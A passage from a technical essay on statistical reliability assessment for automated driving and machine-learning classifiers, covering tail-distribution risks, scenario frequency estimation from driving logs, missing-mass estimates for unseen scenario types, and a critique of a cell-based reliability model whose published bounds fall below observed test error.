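The uncovered mass often lies in the tails of the distribution, where data are scarcest and the assumed shape has the greatest effect. Suppose certificates cover every value of one input within five standard deviations of its mean. If the input is normally distributed, it falls outside that range with a probability of about 6 in 10 million, which meets a target of one in a million. If it follows a Student t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails, scaled to the same variance, the probability is about 1.3 in 1,000, more than 2,000 times as high. To leave only one in a million uncovered, the certificates would have to reach 22 standard deviations under the t distribution, compared with 4.9 under the normal.

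Ordinary checks may not distinguish these two distributions. Their cumulative probabilities never differ by more than 0.04. With 300 observations, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5% level rejects the normal distribution only if the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the data and that of the normal exceeds about 0.078. The test will therefore usually fail to reject the normal distribution when the data come from the t distribution. About two in three samples of that size from the t distribution contain no value beyond five standard deviations.

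A chi-squared test, which compares the number of observations in each of several bins with the expected number, has a different weakness. Each bin should usually have an expected count of at least five, so testing for a normal distribution with a bin for values beyond five standard deviations would take almost 9 million observations in total. But in very large samples, the test rejects almost any distribution. Stefani and colleagues found that, with 1.97 million rows, it rejected the uniform distribution for the time to closest approach, although the simulation was designed to produce nearly uniform values.

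They therefore measure the size of the difference instead, but this can also miss differences in the tails. The divergence of the t distribution from the normal one is only about 0.025, which is excellent on their scale. They also use Cramér's V, which is derived from the chi-squared statistic and is more sensitive to values where the assumed distribution predicts hardly any. It can detect a heavy tail only if the bins extend into the tail and the sample contains values there.

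It is safer to use the fitted density only where data are plentiful and to bound the tail by counting. If none of 10,000 independent operational values lies beyond five standard deviations, the 95% upper confidence bound on the tail probability is roughly 500 times the value a normal distribution gives, but it holds whatever the shape of the tail. Sometimes the ODD can exclude the tail instead. If the ODD excludes crosswinds above 23 m/s and the car reliably detects them, the calculation no longer depends on how often stronger winds occur, although the car still needs a safe response to them.

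## Estimating how often each driving scenario occurs

Engineers can seldom write down a density over camera images, but they can count how often a car meets certain situations. A scenario type is a class of such situations. One example is a cut-in, where another vehicle changes lanes and ends up directly ahead. If pᵢ is the share of demands that belong to type i, and uᵢ is an upper limit on the failure probability within that type, then

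P(F) ≤ Σ pᵢuᵢ,

provided that every demand belongs to at least one type. The pedestrian detector's four driving conditions were a simple case of this sum.

For risk per hour, it is easier to count encounters. With λᵢ for the average number of encounters with type i in an hour,

failures per hour ≤ Σ λᵢuᵢ.

Suppose a car meets an average of 20 braking vehicles an hour and fails on at most one in 10 million, and meets an average of five cut-ins an hour and fails on at most one in a million. It then has at most 0.000002 + 0.000005 = 0.000007 failures per hour on average. Cut-ins contribute more to this limit even though they are rarer. The encounters don't have to be independent, because averages can be added whether or not they are.

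Scenario types may also overlap. de Gelder, Elrofai and colleagues (2021) note in *Risk Quantification for Automated Driving Systems in Real-World Driving Scenarios* that adding the risks of overlapping types still gives an upper limit on the total risk, because an event such as a vehicle cutting in and then braking is counted twice. Omitting a type can make the sum too low, so the list also needs a type for uneventful driving, when a car can still steer off an empty road.

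*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) allows the frequency of a scenario type to be either a rate or a share of driving time. The two are easy to confuse. Five cut-ins an hour that last six seconds each take up 0.8% of the time, but an hourly total has to be calculated from the rate of five per hour. The paper also limits the accident rate for each scenario type separately, so splitting one type into ten would permit ten times as many accidents across those ten as the original type was allowed.

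The product can also be solved for the failure probability allowed in a scenario. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a method for analysing errors in automated driving, takes the frequency of a set of hazardous conditions as given and sets an upper bound on how often the system may misbehave in them. For example, if cut-ins may cause at most 10⁻⁸ failures per hour and the car meets five an hour, it may fail in at most two of every billion cut-ins.

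### Gaps and speeds inside each type

A frequency says nothing about how hard the encounters are. A vehicle that cuts in 60 metres ahead at the same speed is harmless, while one that cuts in 8 metres ahead and is 10 m/s slower leaves less than a second to react. The limit uᵢ therefore depends on the distribution of gap, speed and other parameters within the type:

uᵢ = P(F and C | type i) + P(U | type i).

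Suppose certificates cover every cut-in that leaves at least two seconds before a collision, and 0.4% of cut-ins leave less time than that. Then uᵢ is 0.004 even if there is no error inside the covered region. At five cut-ins an hour, the car meets an uncovered cut-in every 50 hours on average.

Estimating how often each scenario occurs is a much smaller problem than estimating a density over pixels, because two or three parameters can describe a cut-in. Those parameters are enough only if the controller receives gaps and speeds directly. For a network that receives images, the bound on failure probability also has to cover differences in vehicles and lighting.

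### Counting scenarios in driving logs

De Gelder and colleagues estimated the frequencies and parameter distributions from 63 hours of driving. Twenty experienced drivers each drove a 50 km route six times, on urban roads, rural roads and highways, in a car with three radars and a camera. A program first tagged what each nearby vehicle was doing, then searched for combinations of tags. For example, it recorded a cut-in when a vehicle's tag changed from "no leading vehicle" to "leading vehicle" while it was changing lanes.

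The count depends on such definitions. The study counts a vehicle ahead as slower if it drives at no more than 90% of the car's speed, and raising the limit to 95% would increase the count. *Processing and Analyzing Real-World Driving Data* (2025) divides its logs at peaks and troughs in speed, with thresholds such as a drop of 5 m/s. A looser definition adds mostly mild encounters, which raises λᵢ and lowers the average failure probability. Their product need not change much, but both figures must use the same definition. If the program misses a tenth of the cut-ins, the true rate is 11% higher than the counted rate, and the missed cut-ins may be unusual.

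De Gelder and colleagues estimated how often each type of encounter leads to a crash when a car uses adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. For each type, they fitted a kernel density to the recorded parameters, drew 10,000 encounters from it and simulated them. Few of these runs ended in a crash, so they fitted another density to the 200 most critical runs, drew 10,000 more encounters from that, and weighted each result by the ratio of the two densities. This technique, called importance sampling, simulates dangerous cases more often without overestimating how common they are.

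In the follow-up *How certain are we that our automated driving system is safe?*, de Gelder and Op den Camp (2023) calculated how uncertain the figures are. The table gives their results for a car whose driver never intervenes, with one standard deviation after each estimate.

| Scenario type | Found in 63 hours | Encounters per hour | Crashes per encounter | Crashes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
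| Vehicle ahead brakes | 1,300 | 20.6 ± 1.2 | 0.0073 ± 0.0015 | 0.151 ± 0.033 |
| Cut-in | 297 | 4.71 ± 0.52 | 0.0019 ± 0.0014 | 0.009 ± 0.007 |
| Approach to a slower vehicle | 291 | 4.62 ± 0.34 | 0.0092 ± 0.0051 | 0.043 ± 0.024 |

Together, the three types result in about one crash every five hours. De Gelder and Op den Camp chose a simple controller and do not present this rate as that of a modern system.

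The earlier study also simulated a driver who can take over, and this changed which scenario type mattered most. With the driver, approaches to slower vehicles caused a moderate or worse injury less than once in a billion hours. Without the driver, the same figures imply about one such injury in 10,000 hours. The driver could do almost nothing about cut-ins, so they caused about three times as many injuries as braking vehicles despite being a quarter as common. An estimate for an automated car can reuse scenario frequencies from human driving, but not crash rates that include a human backup.

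The frequencies only partly apply to other driving conditions and other driving systems. The recordings come from one route in daytime and good weather. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) also argues that the frequency of a scenario type depends on the driving system. For instance, other vehicles cut in more often in front of a car that leaves long gaps.

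Rare conditions within a scenario type also need their own frequencies. When de Gelder and colleagues limited the car's braking to 3 m/s², as on a slippery road, the injury risk from vehicles braking ahead rose about fiftyfold. If roads were that slippery 1% of the time, the average risk would be about 1.5 times the normal risk. This assumes that vehicles ahead brake equally often on slippery and dry roads, which de Gelder and colleagues acknowledge may be hard to justify.

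### How uncertain the frequencies are

Suppose 45 of 1,000 independent demands occur in fog. The estimated frequency is 0.045, with a standard error of √(0.045 × 0.955 / 1,000), or about 0.0066. The usual 95% interval is therefore 0.045 ± 0.013.

A Bayesian estimate also depends on a prior. The imprecise Dirichlet model avoids choosing one by using every prior of a given total weight, *s*. For *m* occurrences in M demands, the estimated frequency then ranges from

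m / (M + s) to (m + s) / (M + s).

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) proposes this interval for the frequencies of different tasks in systems of cooperating language models. With s = 2, the fog interval runs from 45/1,002 to 47/1,002, or 0.0449 to 0.0469. The prior acts like two extra demands, with neither in fog at the lower end of the interval and both in fog at the upper end.

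This interval is about thirteen times narrower than the sampling interval because it reflects only how much the estimate depends on the prior, not the chance that the 1,000 demands happened to include unusually much or little fog. To cover both, the assessor can calculate a 95% credible interval for each prior and take the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit, which gives about 0.033 to 0.061. Relying on the narrower interval is most dangerous for conditions that never occurred in the sample. With no fog in 1,000 demands, the imprecise Dirichlet interval would end at 0.002, below the 95% limit of 0.003 from the 3/n rule.

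#### Drives and frames

Both intervals assume independent demands. If the 1,000 demands came from 20 drives with 50 demands each, all 45 in fog might come from a single drive. The data would then contain one foggy drive in 20, and the 95% upper limit on the share of foggy drives would be about 0.22. If drives are equally long, the share of demands in fog cannot exceed the share of foggy drives, so the same limit applies to it. A much lower limit would be justified only if fog rarely lasts for a whole drive. Treating the demands as independent would give 0.057. Counting every video frame as a demand would make the error much worse.

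Repeated tests raise the same problem. Tunctürk and colleagues gave each of three language models nine test cases, ten times each, and put the effective sample size between 9 and 267. Counting cases instead of runs raised the upper end of the best model's estimated failure probability from 0.036 to 0.34.

Encounters on the road also come in clusters. A Poisson model assumes that encounters occur independently at a constant rate, so the standard deviation of the estimated rate is the square root of the count, divided by the number of hours. For the 1,300 braking vehicles this would be 0.57 per hour, but de Gelder and Op den Camp found 1.2 from the variation between hours. The rate estimated from the 1,300 encounters is therefore only about as precise as one from 295 independent encounters, and the rate from the 297 cut-ins only about as precise as one from 82. De Gelder and colleagues had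 already rejected the Poisson model for all three types, probably because the rate changes with the road, the driver and the time of day.

Comparing whole hours accounts for clusters within an hour, but not for conditions that last longer. De Gelder and Op den Camp found some evidence that the number of approaches to slower vehicles is correlated between successive hours (p = 0.023), and they warn that their uncertainty estimate for that rate may be inaccurate. Comparing whole days or drivers would be more cautious, but 20 drivers on one route provide few independent units.

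### Combining two sets of estimates

The frequency and the failure limit for each type are both estimates, so either may be wrong. Suppose that, besides the 45 fog demands in 1,000, the network has passed all 500 independent tests in fog. To limit fog's contribution to the overall failure probability at 95% confidence, engineers can allow a 2.5% chance of error for each estimate. The frequency is then at most 0.060 and the failure probability in fog at most 0.0074, so fog contributes at most 0.00044.

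Multiplying two ordinary 95% limits would give 0.00034, but the chance that at least one of them is wrong could be as high as 10%. Splitting a 5% error allowance between the two limits keeps that chance at or below 5%, even when both estimates come from the same recordings, because the chance of at least one error never exceeds the sum of the separate chances.

The 5% chance of error need not be split equally. With 0.5% for the frequency and 4.5% for the failure probability, fog's limit falls to 0.00040, because the frequency is known fairly well and allowing less error there raises its limit only slightly. Engineers have to choose the split before they see the data. With 20 types there are 40 limits, and an equal split leaves 0.125% for each, which turns the 3/n rule into 6.7/n.

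The frequencies of non-overlapping types must also add up to 1, so they cannot all be at their upper limits. A tighter calculation starts every type at its lower limit, then assigns the remaining probability in descending order of uᵢ, raising each type to its upper limit before moving to the next, until no probability remains.

De Gelder and Op den Camp combine standard deviations instead. If λ and *u* are the estimated rate and crash probability, with standard deviations σ_λ and σ_u, the variance of their product is approximately

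λ²σ_u² + u²σ_λ² + σ_λ²σ_u².

The first term, which comes from the uncertain crash probability, makes up 93% of the variance for braking vehicles, 97% for cut-ins and 98% for slower vehicles. More hours of counting would help mainly by capturing more rare, dangerous encounters. After about 37 hours, a single approach at 27.9 m/s to a vehicle travelling at 11.5 m/s visibly raised the estimated risk for that scenario type. More simulations would hardly help, since their limited number contributes at most about a tenth as much uncertainty as the limited recordings.

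The formula assumes that errors in the rate and the crash probability are uncorrelated. De Gelder and Op den Camp justify this by saying that both estimates are unbiased, but unbiased estimates from the same 63 hours can still be correlated. For instance, heavy traffic could produce both more cut-ins and shorter gaps. The assumption probably matters little here because one term dominates. Even so, the result is a standard deviation, not a guaranteed limit.

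#### The cost of dividing the tests

Haensel, Adriano and colleagues (2020), in *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing*, estimate the overall failure probability as

Σ pᵢ / (2 + tᵢ),

where tᵢ is the number of tests of type i, all passed. The fraction 1/(2 + tᵢ) is the average failure probability for an assessor who began by regarding every value as equally likely. It is about a third of the 95% limit, 3/tᵢ, so the sum is an estimate and not an upper limit.

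Separate limits for each type also need more tests than one limit for the whole domain. If a network passes 10,000 tests drawn in proportion to operation, the overall limit is 0.0003. If the same tests are instead used to set separate limits for the pedestrian detector's four conditions, a condition with tᵢ tests has a limit of 3/tᵢ. Each condition then contributes 0.0003 to the total, which comes to 0.0012 even before the 5% is split among the four limits. The best allocation makes tᵢ proportional to the square root of the condition's frequency pᵢ, which lowers the total to about 0.0007. Separate limits are worth the extra tests when the frequencies are uncertain or likely to change, because engineers can recalculate the sum without repeating the tests.

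### Scenario types that nobody has recorded

A list of scenario types is useful for a bound only if it leaves little out. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, found that practitioners keep adding scenarios from road data and generators but have no established method for deciding when they have enough.

If a single type named in advance, such as a vehicle driving the wrong way, occurs λ times an hour and follows a Poisson model, the chance of not seeing it in T hours is e^(−λT). This falls to 5% when λT is about 3, so a type absent from 10,000 hours may still occur up to about three times per 10,000 hours, at 95% confidence. If the encounters come in groups of four, that limit applies to the number of groups, and the limit on encounters rises to about 12 per 10,000 hours.

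Many scenario types may also be absent from the sample, and a limit on the probability of each does not limit their total probability. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) separates these two problems and calls the total probability of everything absent from the sample the missing mass. The missing mass is the relevant quantity for a failure bound.

#### The Good–Turing estimate

The standard estimate of the missing mass is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. According to *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011), it comes from I. J. Good and Alan Turing's work on the German Enigma cipher.

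To see why, we can remove one recorded scenario from the log and treat it as the next one to occur. Its type is new only if no other scenario in the log shares it. The fraction of recorded scenarios whose type appears only once is therefore a good estimate of the probability that the next real scenario will be of a new type.

If 12 types appear exactly once in a log of 10,000 scenarios, the estimated missing mass is 12/10,000, or 0.0012. At 30 scenarios an hour, roughly the combined rate of the three types above, the car would meet an unrecorded type about once every 28 hours.

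*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) explains that the estimate is slightly too high on average, by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. But the estimate from any one log may still be misleading, and the guarantees that hold for every distribution are loose. With 10,000 scenarios, the guarantee in *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* adds about 0.05 to the estimate at 95% confidence, which is about forty times the estimate.

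Engineers can get a much tighter limit with the method they use for P(U). They first fix the list of types, then count how many fresh, independent scenarios are of a type not on the list. If 12 out of 10,000 are, the unlisted types have a total probability of at most about 0.0019 at 95% confidence.

Types with only one or two recorded examples are a problem too, because that is too few to fit a parameter distribution. The Good–Turing method can still estimate how likely these types are as a group. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) describes how to estimate the total probability of all types seen k times from the number of types seen k + 1 times. If five types appear exactly twice in the log of 10,000, the types seen once have a total probability of about 2 × 5 / 10,000 = 0.001. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) builds on the same idea to estimate how much of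 a machine-learning system's operation falls in conditions with too little data, and applies the estimate to sensing devices.

#### The coupon-collector argument

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, compare the search for scenario types to the coupon collector's problem of finding how many random football stickers one must buy to complete a set. They take the known types with their frequencies, add an imaginary undiscovered type with a chosen probability, p_new, and scale the other frequencies down so that the total stays 1. They then simulate drawing scenarios until every type has appeared, and repeat this many times to find how many draws are enough in, say, 99% of cases.

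Hauer and colleagues give the example of an invented highway catalogue, with 45 types from 50,000 scenarios. With p_new = 0.0001, they need 46,561 scenarios for 99% confidence, according to their simulation, so they conclude that the catalogue is complete down to that probability. With p_new = 0.00001, they would need 512,982 and would have to continue collecting data.

When the imaginary type is much rarer than all the others, the simulation adds little to the Poisson calculation. By that calculation, the chance of missing a type of probability 0.0001 falls to 1% after about 46,050 draws, which is almost the same as the simulated figure. The conclusion also applies to only one type at a time. A hundred undiscovered types with a probability of 0.00001 each would fall below this threshold and go unnoticed, but their total probability would be 0.001.

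Hauer and colleagues found that the number of known scenario types hardly affects the required number of scenarios. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) report the opposite in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*. They trained a neural network to categorize three-second scenes filmed by drone on German highways. With p_new = 0.001 and 95% confidence, the required number of scenarios rose from 3,853 for 64 categories to 29,986 for 128 and 35,773 for 253.

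These findings are compatible because the simulation runs until every known type has appeared again, so a known type rarer than p_new determines the result. This is why one of Hauer and colleagues' own catalogues, which has types with probabilities as low as 0.0001, needed about 46,000 scenarios instead of 3,000. Roßberg and colleagues had 9,841 training scenes, and a category with a single scene would need about 29,500 draws, close to their result for 128 categories. With p_new = 0.00001, all three of their catalogues need about 300,000. Waiting for known types to reappear gives no information about undiscovered ones, so the Poisson calculation or a count on fresh data is a more direct way to assess them.

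The highway categories are also a weak source of frequencies because Roßberg and colleagues balanced their data so that left lane changes, right lane changes and staying in lane were about equally common, which they are not on a real highway. The network also assigns each scene to the nearest category, however far away, so it would put a new kind of situation in an existing category instead of showing that a category is missing.

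Hauer and colleagues also warn that more driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal the scenarios of the mountains.

### Adding an "other" type

The safest way to complete the list is to add a type called "other" for every encounter that fits none of the rest. With no evidence about how the network behaves there, its failure limit is 1:

failures per hour ≤ Σ λᵢuᵢ + λ_other.

Suppose the known types contribute at most 0.000007 failures per hour, as in the first example, and 10,000 fresh hours contain no encounter of type "other". Then λ_other is at most 0.0003 per hour under a Poisson model, and the upper bound on the total failure rate is about 0.000307 per hour. Even with perfect performance on every known type, the bound would still be 0.0003, or one failure in about 3,300 hours.

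The amount of driving therefore limits how low the bound can go. A bound of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour would require 30 million hours of driving with no unclassified encounters. At an assumed average of 25 mph, Waymo's 170.7 million driverless miles amount to about 6.8 million hours, and the lowest bound they could support is 4.4 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour.

Some encounters will fit no type. If 50 turn up in 10,000 hours, λ_other is at most about 0.0063 per hour. Engineers can study these encounters and add new types, but those 10,000 hours no longer count as fresh data because the list was changed to fit them. They can also re-create the 50 encounters in simulation and test the network on them, which may show that it handles most of them well. That evidence applies to situations like those 50 and does not bound the failure probability in untyped encounters that have yet to occur.

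A monitor with a fallback could lower the contribution of "other" without anyone knowing what it contains, but only if the monitor reliably recognises unfamiliar situations. Engineers measure its miss rate on situations they have recorded or invented. For a type of situation nobody has thought of, they have no measured miss rate to put into the formula, so the cautious choice is again 1.

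## A worked method: assembling cell results into one reliability figure

Scenario types divide driving into a few dozen classes. The reliability assessment model of Zhao and colleagues uses the same kind of weighted sum over thousands of small cells of a classifier's input space. Dong and colleagues extended the model to camera images and tried it on two vehicles. The cell errors in these experiments are estimated from random samples rather than proven. The researchers describe formal certificates as an option but did not use them for any overall result.

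### The four steps

The main example comes from a student competition that Siemens ran in 2021. One player chooses a region of a square and a probability distribution over the square, draws points from that distribution, and labels each point red if it lies in the region and green if it doesn't. The other player trains a classifier on the points and has to justify an upper bound on the probability that it mislabels the next point. A real task of this kind would be telling a red light from a green one. Siemens suggests that a bound of 10⁻³ or lower could be enough for safety-related uses, and asks for much lower bounds for safety-critical ones.

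The model proceeds as follows:

1. Cut the square into cells small enough to contain only one true label each. Dong and colleagues estimated the separation distance r at 0.004013 and chose cells with sides of 0.004, which makes 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
2. Estimate each cell's probability. They fitted a kernel density to the points and multiplied its value at the cell's centre by the cell's area, 0.000016. Refitting the density to resampled data gave a variance.
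3. Estimate each cell's error. They gave the cell a label, drew random points uniformly from it, and counted the share that the classifier labelled differently.
4. Multiply each cell's probability by its error and add up the results.

With wᵢ for a cell's estimated probability and eᵢ for its estimated error, the failure probability is estimated as Σ wᵢeᵢ, and the variance of this estimate as

Σ [eᵢ² Var(wᵢ) + wᵢ² Var(eᵢ) + Var(wᵢ) Var(eᵢ)].

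De Gelder and Op den Camp use this formula for encounter rates and crash probabilities; here it is summed over cells. If the total is roughly normally distributed, the 97.5% upper bound is the estimate plus 1.96 standard deviations.

Suppose a cell has a probability of 0.002 with a standard deviation of 0.0002, and an error rate of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.01. It contributes 0.0001 to the sum, with a standard deviation of about 0.000022. A hundred such cells contribute 0.01. If their estimation errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the total is 0.00022. If they all go in the same direction, it is 0.0022.

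The third step needs a true label for every cell. If all the labelled points in a cell have the same label, the cell takes that label. If their labels differ, the classifier is assumed to fail throughout the cell. A cell with no labelled points takes the label that the classifier most often gives to random points in it.

### Bounds below the test error

Dong and colleagues report results for the main example and for two additional artificial datasets, one with sparse training points and one with dense ones.

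| Dataset | Cells | Test error | Plain average of cell errors | Weighted estimate | Stated 97.5% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 62,500 | 0.0180 | 0.002982 | 0.004891 | 0.004899 |
| Sparse | 62,500 | 0.0800 | 0.008025 | 0.008290 | 0.008319 |
| Dense | 250,000 | 0.0079 | 0.004739 | 0.005249 | 0.005252 |

In the main example, the weighted estimate is higher than the plain average because the classifier makes most of its mistakes near the middle of the square, where points are most common. The two would be equal if every cell were equally probable.

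The stated bound is lower than the observed test error in all three cases, by a factor of almost ten for the sparse dataset. This discrepancy is serious because Siemens Mobility describes the competition data as correctly labelled, independent and representative, and the test error on such data directly estimates the failure probability.

Chance could explain the gap in the main example only if the test set were small, and neither paper gives its size. With 500 test points, an error of 0.0180 would mean nine mistakes. A classifier whose true failure probability equaled the stated bound of 0.0049 would make nine or more mistakes in about one in a thousand tests of that size. Those 500 results alone would give a 97.5% upper confidence limit of about 0.034, seven times that bound.

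Dong and colleagues explain that classifiers trained on these simple datasets are very robust, so the cell errors are lower than the test error, and their model gives a figure between the two. But a classifier that gives the same wrong answer throughout a cell is also perfectly robust there. If the test points come from the input distribution, there is no reason to expect the true failure probability to be well below the test error.

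#### A column that probably holds standard deviations

The published table also lists a "variance" for each estimate, which is 0.000004 for the main example. The stated bound follows only if that number is a standard deviation, since 0.004891 + 1.96 × 0.000004 = 0.004899. If it were a variance, the standard deviation would be 0.002 and the bound would be about 0.0088, and the bounds for the sparse and dense datasets would be about 0.0156 and 0.0080.

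All three printed bounds fit the standard deviations to within rounding, so the column heading is probably wrong. But even the wider bounds are below the test error for the main example and the sparse dataset, and the one for the dense dataset is only just above it.

### Where the errors may have gone

#### Labels from the classifier itself

If the classifier fails on an input, either its answer differs from the label assigned to the cell, or that label is wrong. Hence

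P(F) ≤ P(answer differs from the cell's label) + P(cell's label is wrong).

The weighted sum estimates only the probability that the answer differs from the cell's label. In the main example, if that estimate and the test error are both accurate, the cell's label must be wrong for at least 0.0180 − 0.0049 = 0.0131 of inputs.

Wrong labels are most likely in empty cells. An empty cell is labelled with the classifier's majority answer, so if the classifier gives the same wrong answer throughout the cell, the estimated error is zero. With two classes, the estimate for an empty cell cannot exceed one half, however bad the classifier is.

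For example, suppose points are evenly spread, the true border between red and green runs straight across the square, and the classifier puts it 0.02 too high. The classifier then mislabels 2% of all points, in a strip five cells high. If those cells are empty, nearly all of them get the wrong label and an error of zero. Only the row containing the classifier's border shows any disagreement, and it contributes at most 0.004 × 0.5 = 0.002, a tenth of the true failure probability.

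A dataset cannot fill more cells than it has points, so most cells may well be empty. With 10,000 points, at least 84% of the 62,500 cells would contain none. The classifier was trained on the labelled points and mislabels only 0.05% of them, so the cells with reliable labels are the ones where it is least likely to be wrong.

The three datasets fit this explanation. The test error is 9.7 times the estimate for the sparse dataset, 3.7 times for the main example and 1.5 times for the dense one. But there are only three datasets, and they differ in more than density.

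Treating cells with two labels as failures does not solve the problem, because Dong and colleagues estimated r from the same points. No two points with different labels are close enough to share a cell, so the rule does not apply until new data arrive. The true border still passes through some cells, because the competition's rules let the red region be any part of the square, with no gap around it. A border from one side of the square to the other must pass through at least 250 cells. With evenly spread points, counting those cells as failures would add at least 0.004 to the result, almost as much as the whole estimate.

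Engineers could check the assigned labels against fresh labelled points. But the same points would also show directly how often the classifier fails.

#### A density fifty times wider than a cell

The kernel density estimate in the main example has a bandwidth of 0.2, chosen by cross-validation, while the cells have sides of 0.004. Each recorded point's probability is therefore spread over thousands of cells. For a cluster of inputs with a standard deviation of 0.02 in each direction, the estimate would flatten the peak about a hundredfold. If the classifier failed only at the centre of that cluster, the estimate would understate the probability of failure by about 99%.

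Resampling the points shows how much the estimated density would change with another sample. A wide bandwidth makes it change very little, even where the estimate is far from the true density, so a low variance does not mean the estimate is accurate.

The bandwidth is less likely to explain the gap for the sparse dataset. Dong and colleagues describe that dataset's distribution as relatively flat, and weighting the cells changes the result only from 0.0080 to 0.0083. If the points are that evenly spread, a more accurate density would not raise the estimate to 0.08.

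#### Cells treated as independent

The variance formula leaves out covariances because the model assumes that the cell estimates are independent. But the estimates are dependent, because the cell probabilities have to add up to 1 and one extra point near the middle of the square raises the estimated probability of thousands of neighbouring cells together.

This makes the bound too narrow, but it cannot explain the whole gap. Even if every cell's estimation error went in the same direction, the standard deviation of the total would be at most √62,500 = 250 times as large. That would raise it from 0.000004 to 0.001 and the bound to about 0.007, still well below 0.018. Covariances also don't affect the estimate itself, which is already too low.

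Dong and colleagues assume independence to keep the mathematics manageable, though they concede that it is hard to justify. They note that other reliability models based on partitions make the same assumption, and suggest that a Bayesian method with a joint prior could remove it. Tunctürk and colleagues move toward this by treating the frequencies of all task types as a single vector whose entries sum to 1.

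### Evaluating only the most probable cells

With too many cells to evaluate, engineers can evaluate only the most probable ones, stop once these hold, say, 99% of the probability, and count the rest as failures. If K is the set of evaluated cells, the estimate becomes

Σ wᵢeᵢ (over the cells in K) + 0.01.

The result cannot fall below 0.01, ten times the competition's target of 10⁻³, even if the classifier makes no mistakes in any evaluated cell. In the main example, the result would be at most 0.0149. This is still below the test error because the extra 0.01 covers only the omitted cells, not wrong labels in the evaluated ones.

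Lowering the floor takes more cells. Suppose the inputs follow a normal distribution around the centre of the square, with a standard deviation of 0.08 in each direction.

| Probability covered | Floor under the result | Cells to evaluate |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 11,600 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 17,400 |
| 99.9999% | 0.000001 | 34,700 |

These cell counts are practical, since Dong and colleagues needed only 0.04 seconds per cell. But if inputs were spread evenly over the square, covering 99% of them would take 99% of the cells. The floor also depends on an accurate density, because a distribution with heavier tails would leave more than 1% of inputs outside the chosen cells.

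This option doesn't work for images. Each image in the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits has 784 pixels, and even splitting each pixel's range in two would make about 10²³⁶ cells. No computer could list them, let alone find the most probable ones, so Dong and colleagues evaluate a random sample of regions instead.

### Using proofs instead of samples

Dong and colleagues suggest that a cell could be assessed with a verifier instead of by sampling. The region the verifier can certify will usually be smaller than the cell, so the cell's error should be bounded by one minus the certified share. They propose setting the error to the certified share itself, which must be a slip, because a cell that is 90% certified would then have an error of 0.9 instead of at most 0.1.

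With qᵢ for the proved share of a cell, the corrected sum is

Σ wᵢ(1 − qᵢ).

If inputs are evenly distributed within each cell, as the model assumes, this is the uncovered mass P(U), and the model becomes a version of the bound P(F and C) + P(U). Wrong labels count toward P(F and C), the probability of failure inside the covered region, which engineers still have to add.

The corrected sum may be far higher than an estimate from samples. Dong and colleagues ran the verifier AI2 on one ball for each of four image classifiers. It could not prove any of the four balls safe, so the bound would have to count them all as failures. Sampling estimated the error at below 10⁻¹⁸ in three of the balls and 0.42 in the fourth. AI2 dates from 2018, and the balls had about three times the usual radius, so a newer verifier might do better on smaller ones. Dong and colleagues did not run AI2 on all the balls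 because that would have taken too much computation.

Ordinary sampling is impractical for measuring an error probability as small as 10⁻¹⁸. Adaptive multilevel splitting can estimate it by breaking the rare event into a chain of more common ones. The program draws random inputs from the ball and keeps the 10% that come closest to changing the classifier's answer. It then generates new inputs at least that close and repeats the selection. If it takes 18 rounds to reach inputs that change the answer, the estimated probability is about 0.1¹⁸. This is efficient, but the search can miss a small pocket of failures away from the inputs it kept, and the estimate would then be too low.

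In a later paper, *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics*, the same group (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) does use proofs to assess a controller that steers an underwater vehicle. They place a small region around each possible starting state, wide enough to include sensor errors, and compute a strip that contains every path the vehicle could take from that region. If the strip does not touch an obstacle, every start in the region is safe. They then weight the regions by how often the vehicle starts in them.

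This also removes the labelling problem, because geometry determines whether a path hits an obstacle and nobody has to specify the correct answer for each region. However, the proof depends on an accurate model of how the vehicle moves. It also requires a position and a map as inputs, so it would not transfer directly to a pedestrian detector.

### Does the image version count frequency twice?

For images, Dong and colleagues use the balls around decoded images in place of cells. Each of the *n* balls has a weight wᵢ equal to the latent density at its code. They then draw *k* of the *n* balls at random, estimate the error eᵢ in each, and calculate the weighted average

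Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

They also assume that the images are representative of those seen in operation. If so, common kinds of image already make up more of the *n* balls and appear more often among the *k*. Weighting by density counts their frequency again, so the average is weighted by the square of the density instead of the density.

Suppose the latent space has two regions of equal size. The first holds 90% of operational images, and the classifier fails on 1% of them. The second holds the other 10%, and the classifier fails on 30% of them. The true failure probability is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.039. A random sample of operational images already contains, on average, nine from the first region for every one from the second. Weighting each image by its density, which is also nine times as high in the first region, changes this ratio to 81 to 1 and lowers the estimate to about 0.0135, roughly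 a third of the true value.

Rare images lose the most weight. Squaring a normal density halves its variance, so values more than three standard deviations from the mean would carry about 0.002% of the total weight instead of 0.27%.

The correct weight for each ball is its share in operation divided by its share in the sample, as in Wiesbrock's re-weighting of cats and dogs. If the sample is drawn from operation, every ball has a weight of 1. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, states the general rule that an estimator has to correct for differences between test and operational frequencies. The published procedure takes its balls from the data, so it should not weight them by density, which would be right if the balls were spread evenly over the latent space.

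The weights greatly affect the published figures. The table below gives the test error and the weighted estimate for classifiers of digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). Adversarial training means training on images that an algorithm has altered to cause mistakes.

| Dataset | Training | Test error | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Normal | 0.0235 | 0.00047 |
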